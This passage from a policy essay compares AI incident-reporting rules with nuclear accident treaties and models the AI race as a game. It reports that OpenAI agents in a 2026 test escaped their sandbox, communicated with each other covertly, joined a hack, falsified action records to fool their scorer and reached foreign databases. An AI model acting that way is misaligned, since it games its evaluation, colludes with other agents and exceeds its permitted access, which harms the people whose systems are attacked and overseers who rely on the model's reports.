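The fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, is less clear-cut. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this expressly rules out the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Some agents did try to falsify records of their actions, apparently to fool the software that scored them rather than any human. It is debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer, and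 the state would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is probably right, but the law's wording leaves more room for argument than he or KQED suggests.

The European rules might have required OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report within five days. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

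### What could outsiders examine?

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. On 26 August, the three published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated without permission, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

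The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and seven agreed questions. They could read about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and interview staff. Several topics were off limits:

- whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the intruders had got
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

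The investigators could not run the main model involved. There was too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it and could not rule out that it had misled them about its own misconduct. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mention, such as some details of how the main model was trained and used.

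These terms resemble those of an IAEA safety mission. The researchers saw a large body of raw evidence within weeks of the event, which is more than most nuclear reviewers get. But in their report they could not answer whether it was safe for OpenAI to carry on, the first question a regulator would ask.

State officials tried to compel answers. In August, fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which long predate modern AI. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated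 Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to foreign government databases of sensitive health information. If so, the harm has already crossed borders, and no treaty obliged the United States to tell the affected government.

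No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman called its effort to understand the problem "extensive and transparent" and said the state was singling the company out for something every major AI lab had found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The second point has some support, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes. KQED points out that other developers may have had such incidents without disclosing them.

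### What changed after the break-in?

In August OpenAI itself asked California for a stricter law. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Such rules would address what went wrong in July, though a large company can also afford them more easily than a small rival can. SB 53 already requires a state department to recommend, by January 2027, updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. That requirement doesn't extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, so widening that definition is up to legislators.

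The federal government chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

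The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. That timing is weak evidence that the two are linked, because calls to slow AI development were also growing that summer. An outside auditor could make it harder for a company to overlook alerts like those of June and July, but how much harder will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

### A warning that no law required

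On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a different kind of danger. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards that the findings do not affect.

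The companies discovered a hazard before anyone was known to have been harmed, so none of California's four triggers applied. The closest nuclear parallel is the RBMK control-rod fault of 1983. Soviet designers reported it to other plants, but operators did not learn how dangerous it was. The two AI companies did better because they told the public what to do about the problem.

They withheld their methods, which is easy to defend because an attacker could use them. They also withheld the dates of their discoveries, which is harder to defend because nobody outside can then judge how prompt the warning was, or how long the US government knew before other governments did. No treaty required Washington to brief anyone, but it did brief Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

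### How do these duties compare with nuclear notification?

California's rule is triggered mostly by harm that has already happened, whereas Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention covers a release that *may* cross a border and *could* matter there. A rule like California's would have covered Chernobyl, where the explosion killed workers at once, but probably not Three Mile Island, which injured nobody. The July break-in was similar to Three Mile Island in that it was serious mainly for what it revealed about future incidents.

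For both nuclear and AI accidents, whoever had the accident judges first whether the rules cover it. A company can abuse this less easily than a government, because prosecutors can demand its records and a court can punish it. Four of the five nuclear powers refused to let any court hear such a case against them. But California's dispute over subpoenas suggests that getting a company's records can be slow.

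AI accidents are harder to detect than nuclear ones. Someone's instruments will pick up a large release of radioactive material, but an AI model that deceives its developer inside the company's network may leave no trace outside it. Outsiders mostly learn of AI incidents from the news. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that documented incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but the figures come from an OECD monitor that draws on press reports, so they partly measure how much journalists wrote about AI.

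SB 53 most closely resembles the response to Chernobyl in its confidentiality. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Officials may share reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but the law makes no provision for telling foreign governments. The radiation readings that Blix obtained from Moscow in 1986 were also kept from the public, but foreign authorities did receive them.

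### Proposals for an incident regime

The most detailed proposal predates the break-in. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, borrows from American rules on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It would work in three stages:

1. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk.
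2. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident. The developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency can coordinate an emergency response.
3. The agency investigates, with access to the model and to documents, and can order every relevant developer to fix the weakness, not only the one that had the incident.

The second stage would bring in near misses, which California's law mostly leaves out. It would also define in advance which events count, as Italy, Austria and Switzerland had wanted the 1986 treaty to do. But the developer writes its own security case, so a company that claims little in it would have little to report, unless the agency can reject a vague one.

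Ortega's scheme would also have missed most of the July 2026 break-in, because it applies only after a model's public release. According to a footnote in the paper, the scheme could extend to models used inside a company. Since the break-in, covering those models looks more urgent than covering released ones.

METR has proposed a less formal system, according to The Decoder, in which AI companies would keep systematic logs of misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them. This could start without legislation, and the August investigation was a first attempt at it. As with the nuclear industry's peer reviews, companies that didn't want to learn about their problems could decline to take part.

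Both proposals would inform people inside one country. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that AI risks cross borders and no single country can contain them, so they propose a global framework centred on the United Nations. Their contributors include Chinese companies and universities as well as Western academics. The framework would cover much more than accident warnings, which may make agreement harder. Governments also have no AI equivalent of the IAEA guidelines that helped the 1986 negotiators finish quickly.

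## Would an AI accident lead rivals to hold back?

An AI accident would make rivals hold back if each side decided that racing was dangerous to itself and trusted the other to decide the same. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an early, fairly mild test of this. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its work, more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing development, and the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. But by early December, no two rivals had publicly agreed to slow down.

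### What a "warning shot" might do

People who work on AI policy often call a serious but survivable accident a "warning shot", and some hope that one would push governments to act. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, argues for this view in detail. The paper, written in March 2026, describes binding international rules on AI as close to impossible, because the United States and China put national advantage first and AI companies had far more money and expertise than their regulators. It argues that a crisis could create "a narrow opening" by making inaction too damaging and weakening those who usually block agreements. Because the opening would soon close, it recommends that governments have draft treaties, technical institutes and diplomatic contacts ready beforehand.

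They argue that Chernobyl led to cooperation "that Cold War tensions had previously blocked". They are right that preparation mattered, since the IAEA already had guidelines and a place to negotiate. But they overstate the role of the Cold War. After Three Mile Island, governments had put off a treaty mainly because they expected negotiations to be slow. And the 1986 treaties covered only warning and assistance.

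Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects a much stronger reaction. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, Russell told a conference in Singapore that after an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, people would say "shut it down", and trillions of dollars of investment would go to waste. Italy did react much like this in 1987, but the wider response to Chernobyl fell far short of a shutdown. The Soviet Union restarted the plant's other three reactors, and other countries went on building, though they started perhaps half as much new capacity as they otherwise would have.

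CNAS worries that an accident would turn Americans against AI and let China "leapfrog" the United States. The nuclear evidence partly supports this, because construction of nuclear plants fell mainly in democracies, so a public backlash may slow only one side of a rivalry. But fear of falling behind would probably also weaken a backlash against AI, whereas no government in 1986 thought it would lose a war by building fewer power stations.

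### Is the nuclear comparison any good?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is software, changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies. They also argue that compliance would be hard to check, and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which policies would fail.

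Most of this debate concerns nuclear weapons and IAEA inspections rather than reactor accidents. Some of the objections matter less for accidents. For example, governments can promise to warn others of an accident without inspecting anyone's software, although they would need to inspect it to verify a promise to slow down.

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, is sceptical of simple comparisons for a different reason. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that critics often make nuclear history look tidier than it was. There was never an obvious line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, so governments had to negotiate one. They adopted the controls they could agree on, even though more reliable ones were available. The 1986 conventions fit this description well.

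AI may also be easier to monitor than most software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the most advanced models need huge data centres and specialised chips. For many steps in making those chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, whereas each internationally controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The argument assumes that the best models will keep needing the most computing power, and it is weaker if a rival can download a model nearly as good as the best.

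### A race with numbers

A simple game shows what an accident would have to change for rivals to hold back. Two rivals each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Now suppose that racing by either side also causes a harm, *d*, that both suffer equally. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Rival's choice | Own choice | No harm | *d* = 1 | *d* = 3 |
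|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hold back | Race | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Race | Hold back | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 0 | −2 |

With a harm of 1, racing is still better whatever the rival does. It gives 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 0 rather than −1 if the rival races. A small accident therefore leaves the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. The incentive to race alone disappears at a harm of 2, where doing so gives 5 − 2 = 3, the same as when both hold back.

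With a harm of 3, each side does better by holding back if its rival holds back (3 rather than 2), but better by racing if its rival races (−2 rather than −3). The two sides are now in an assurance game, and if neither trusts the other, both will keep racing even after a frightening accident.

The game also shows that the rivals need less trust in each other when both believe racing is more dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. With a harm of 3, holding back is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above one half. For any harm *d* above 2, holding back is better if *p* is above 1/(*d* − 1), which is one quarter when the harm is 5.

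### How a fix or a scapegoat restarts the race

Suppose that after the accident both sides adopt a new safety procedure and believe it has reduced the harm from 3 to 1. Racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race. If the procedure works as well as they think, each gets 0, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. If the harm is still 3, each gets −2.

A working procedure is still an improvement if the two sides would have raced anyway, because it raises the result from −2 to 0. Whether it helps overall depends on whether they had a real chance of holding back. Hatz describes a more detailed model by Stafford and colleagues that has a similar result. In that model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

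Something like this happened with the RBMK reactors, because the modifications that made them safer also made it easier to justify running them for decades longer.

Blame can have the same effect even if nothing has been fixed. If one side decides that the accident happened because its rival was careless, it still expects a harm of 3 if the rival races, but only 1 if it races alone. Racing alone now looks worth 4 to it, more than the 3 it gets if both hold back, so it races whatever the rival does. Complacency on one side is therefore enough to restart the race, because the rival does better by racing once it expects the other side to race, even if it believes that racing is equally dangerous for everyone.

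This reasoning was common after Chernobyl because blaming reckless staff and an unusual reactor let Soviet and Western officials carry on much as before. American AI companies could less easily blame OpenAI for the July break-in, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. A Chinese official could still have blamed all three incidents on American carelessness.

### Reactor accidents and AI accidents

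Chernobyl differed from the July break-in in ways that affect how governments respond. WannaCry, a computer attack in May 2017, is a useful third case. It locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and the attackers demanded payment to release them. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss it in detail.

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | WannaCry, 2017 | OpenAI break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
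| Visible harm across borders | Contaminated food in much of Europe | Cancelled hospital appointments in Britain, about $8 billion in losses worldwide | Little that the public could see |
| Clear cause | Source known within days, technical cause disputed for years | Known software flaw; attackers identified later | Source known within about nine days, the agents' motives only partly |
| Existing international agency | Yes, the IAEA | None with authority over it | None |
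| Who was responsible | A state-run plant | Hackers linked to North Korea | A private company |
| Can rivals improve safety without giving up an advantage? | Largely | Partly | Only for some measures |

WannaCry did visible harm in many countries but led to little new international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was because no institution had the authority and procedures to respond. They credit the attack with clarifying which targets states regard as off limits, but the relevant United Nations norms date from 2015, two years before the attack, according to a footnote. A serious AI accident could easily lead to just as little new governance, because there is still no AI equivalent of the IAEA.

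They also conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce thorough reform if it hurts all the major powers equally, as the 2008 financial crisis did. Chernobyl led to treaties quickly even though the fallout did almost no damage in the United States, so equal harm is not necessary for a quick treaty. Those treaties were modest, however, which fits their conclusion about thorough reform.

Private ownership of AI companies could make it easier or harder to hold back after an accident. A company can keep an accident quiet and lobby against new rules, but a government can order it to stop, which no foreign government could do to the Soviet nuclear ministry. However, a government may protect a company that is central to its plans for beating a rival.

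The most important difference is that AI safety cannot always be separated from the rivalry. In 1986 the superpowers could cooperate on reactors because they were not competing over them. Some AI safety measures would likewise give away little to rivals, such as a company explaining how it isolates its tests or a government warning that rogue agents are attacking foreign networks. But anyone who slows the development of better models risks losing the lead. Even sharing safety methods can be difficult. Hatz cites a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technology took a lot of trust because it could expose sensitive information.

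### Could AI produce more restraint than Chernobyl?

This close link between safety and the rivalry may also make an AI accident more persuasive than Chernobyl was. Gorbachev had to argue that an accident at a power station showed the danger of nuclear missiles, and his generals could accept the clean-up without accepting that argument. If a company lost control of an advanced model, the accident would involve the technology the rivals were racing to build, and whoever built it next would face the greatest danger.

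The game above may also be too pessimistic, because the harm in it is the same whether one side races or both do. If each racer can lose control of its own systems, a second racer adds to the danger. If it adds more than 1 to the harm, each side does better by holding back even if its rival races, so neither needs to trust the other.

Governments have also shown that they can delay AI models. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March that the US government preferred to shield the industry from regulation. But by the end of July, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those decisions concerned who could use finished models, which is easier to control than how fast companies develop new ones.

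There is strong financial pressure against holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that about 40 percent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. A slowdown would therefore hurt many voters' savings as well as a few companies. Axios also reported fears that Chinese developers would catch up if American ones slowed alone.

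An accident could also make racing look more valuable. A model that escaped and broke into well-defended networks would show what its owner could do on purpose, whereas the Chernobyl explosion did not show anyone how to build a better weapon. If the accident raises the value of racing alone from 5 to 7, the harm has to exceed 4, rather than 2, before holding back makes sense. If both sides then believed the harm was 3, they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. This seems the strongest reason to expect less restraint than after Chernobyl, at least if the accident is a cyberattack. An accident with no military use, such as a failure that shut down hospitals in several countries, would be less likely to make racing look more valuable.

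### What happened after July

Calls to slow AI development had begun before the break-in. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated way to pause it, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. So the break-in strengthened an existing campaign, much as Chernobyl strengthened Gorbachev's.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A week later, more than 1,300 had signed, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI work, though they did not yet ask anyone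 to slow down. They argued that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter with comments for and against it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed it, thought an agreement could start with just the United States and China. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, considered the wording far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once.

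Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories' account sounds more like an assurance game, since they seem willing to hold back if others do. But they may not speak for their employers' investors or for most of their colleagues. According to one count cited by thezvi, the signatories made up about 4 percent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations.

OpenAI held back alone for a while. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. In early September, the company released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around then that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause set OpenAI back, but it ended or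 narrowed before any rival had agreed to match it.

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" and urged the companies to coordinate.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of self-interest

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposals. In September he suggested that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

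Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and let the government block risky training. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states get ahead.

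The November plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Karpf, who wants stricter regulation, had raised a related worry in September, saying that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so it should not decide how fast everyone may go.

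In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July letter, answered similar accusations by saying that the signatories he knew were sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can also propose rules that favour their employer. Outside evaluators and risk assessments cost a small company relatively more than a large one. The speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest, because whichever company was furthest ahead in using AI to build AI would lose the most from it. It could still protect that company's lead if it held everyone else back for just as long.

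China has more reason than American start-ups to object. Amodei wants it to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting its supply of advanced chips. Hatz's review covers the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. On one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's defenders could answer that export controls give democracies enough time to slow down. But if restraint would leave China permanently behind, mutual restraint is no longer worth 3 to both sides, and China has less reason to choose it, however dangerous it thinks racing is.

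### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the "next round" of talks would be in November, which implies that some had already taken place. The sentences announcing the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not specify what counts as an incident, who would make contact or how soon. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

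A channel like this could matter if an AI system attacked Chinese networks and Beijing had to decide within hours whether the US government was responsible. Agreeing to it is a small commitment, because neither side has to slow its AI development or let anyone inspect its models. It resembles the 1986 treaty's duty to warn in these respects, although even that treaty listed what a government had to report.

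Xi sounded more worried than Trump. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that people must stay in control of it, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay said that advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that rapidly self-improving AI could endanger human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

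The essay suggests that some people close to the Chinese leadership believe the harm from racing could be very large. It is weaker evidence that China would hold back, since a government that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. American officials could suspect this motive, just as some of their predecessors regarded the Soviet pause in nuclear testing as propaganda. It would be more convincing if either government delayed a model it wanted and let the other verify the delay. Wilkinson and colleagues think China could not accept outside access to its companies' model weights and training, so the two governments would first have to find something less sensitive to check.
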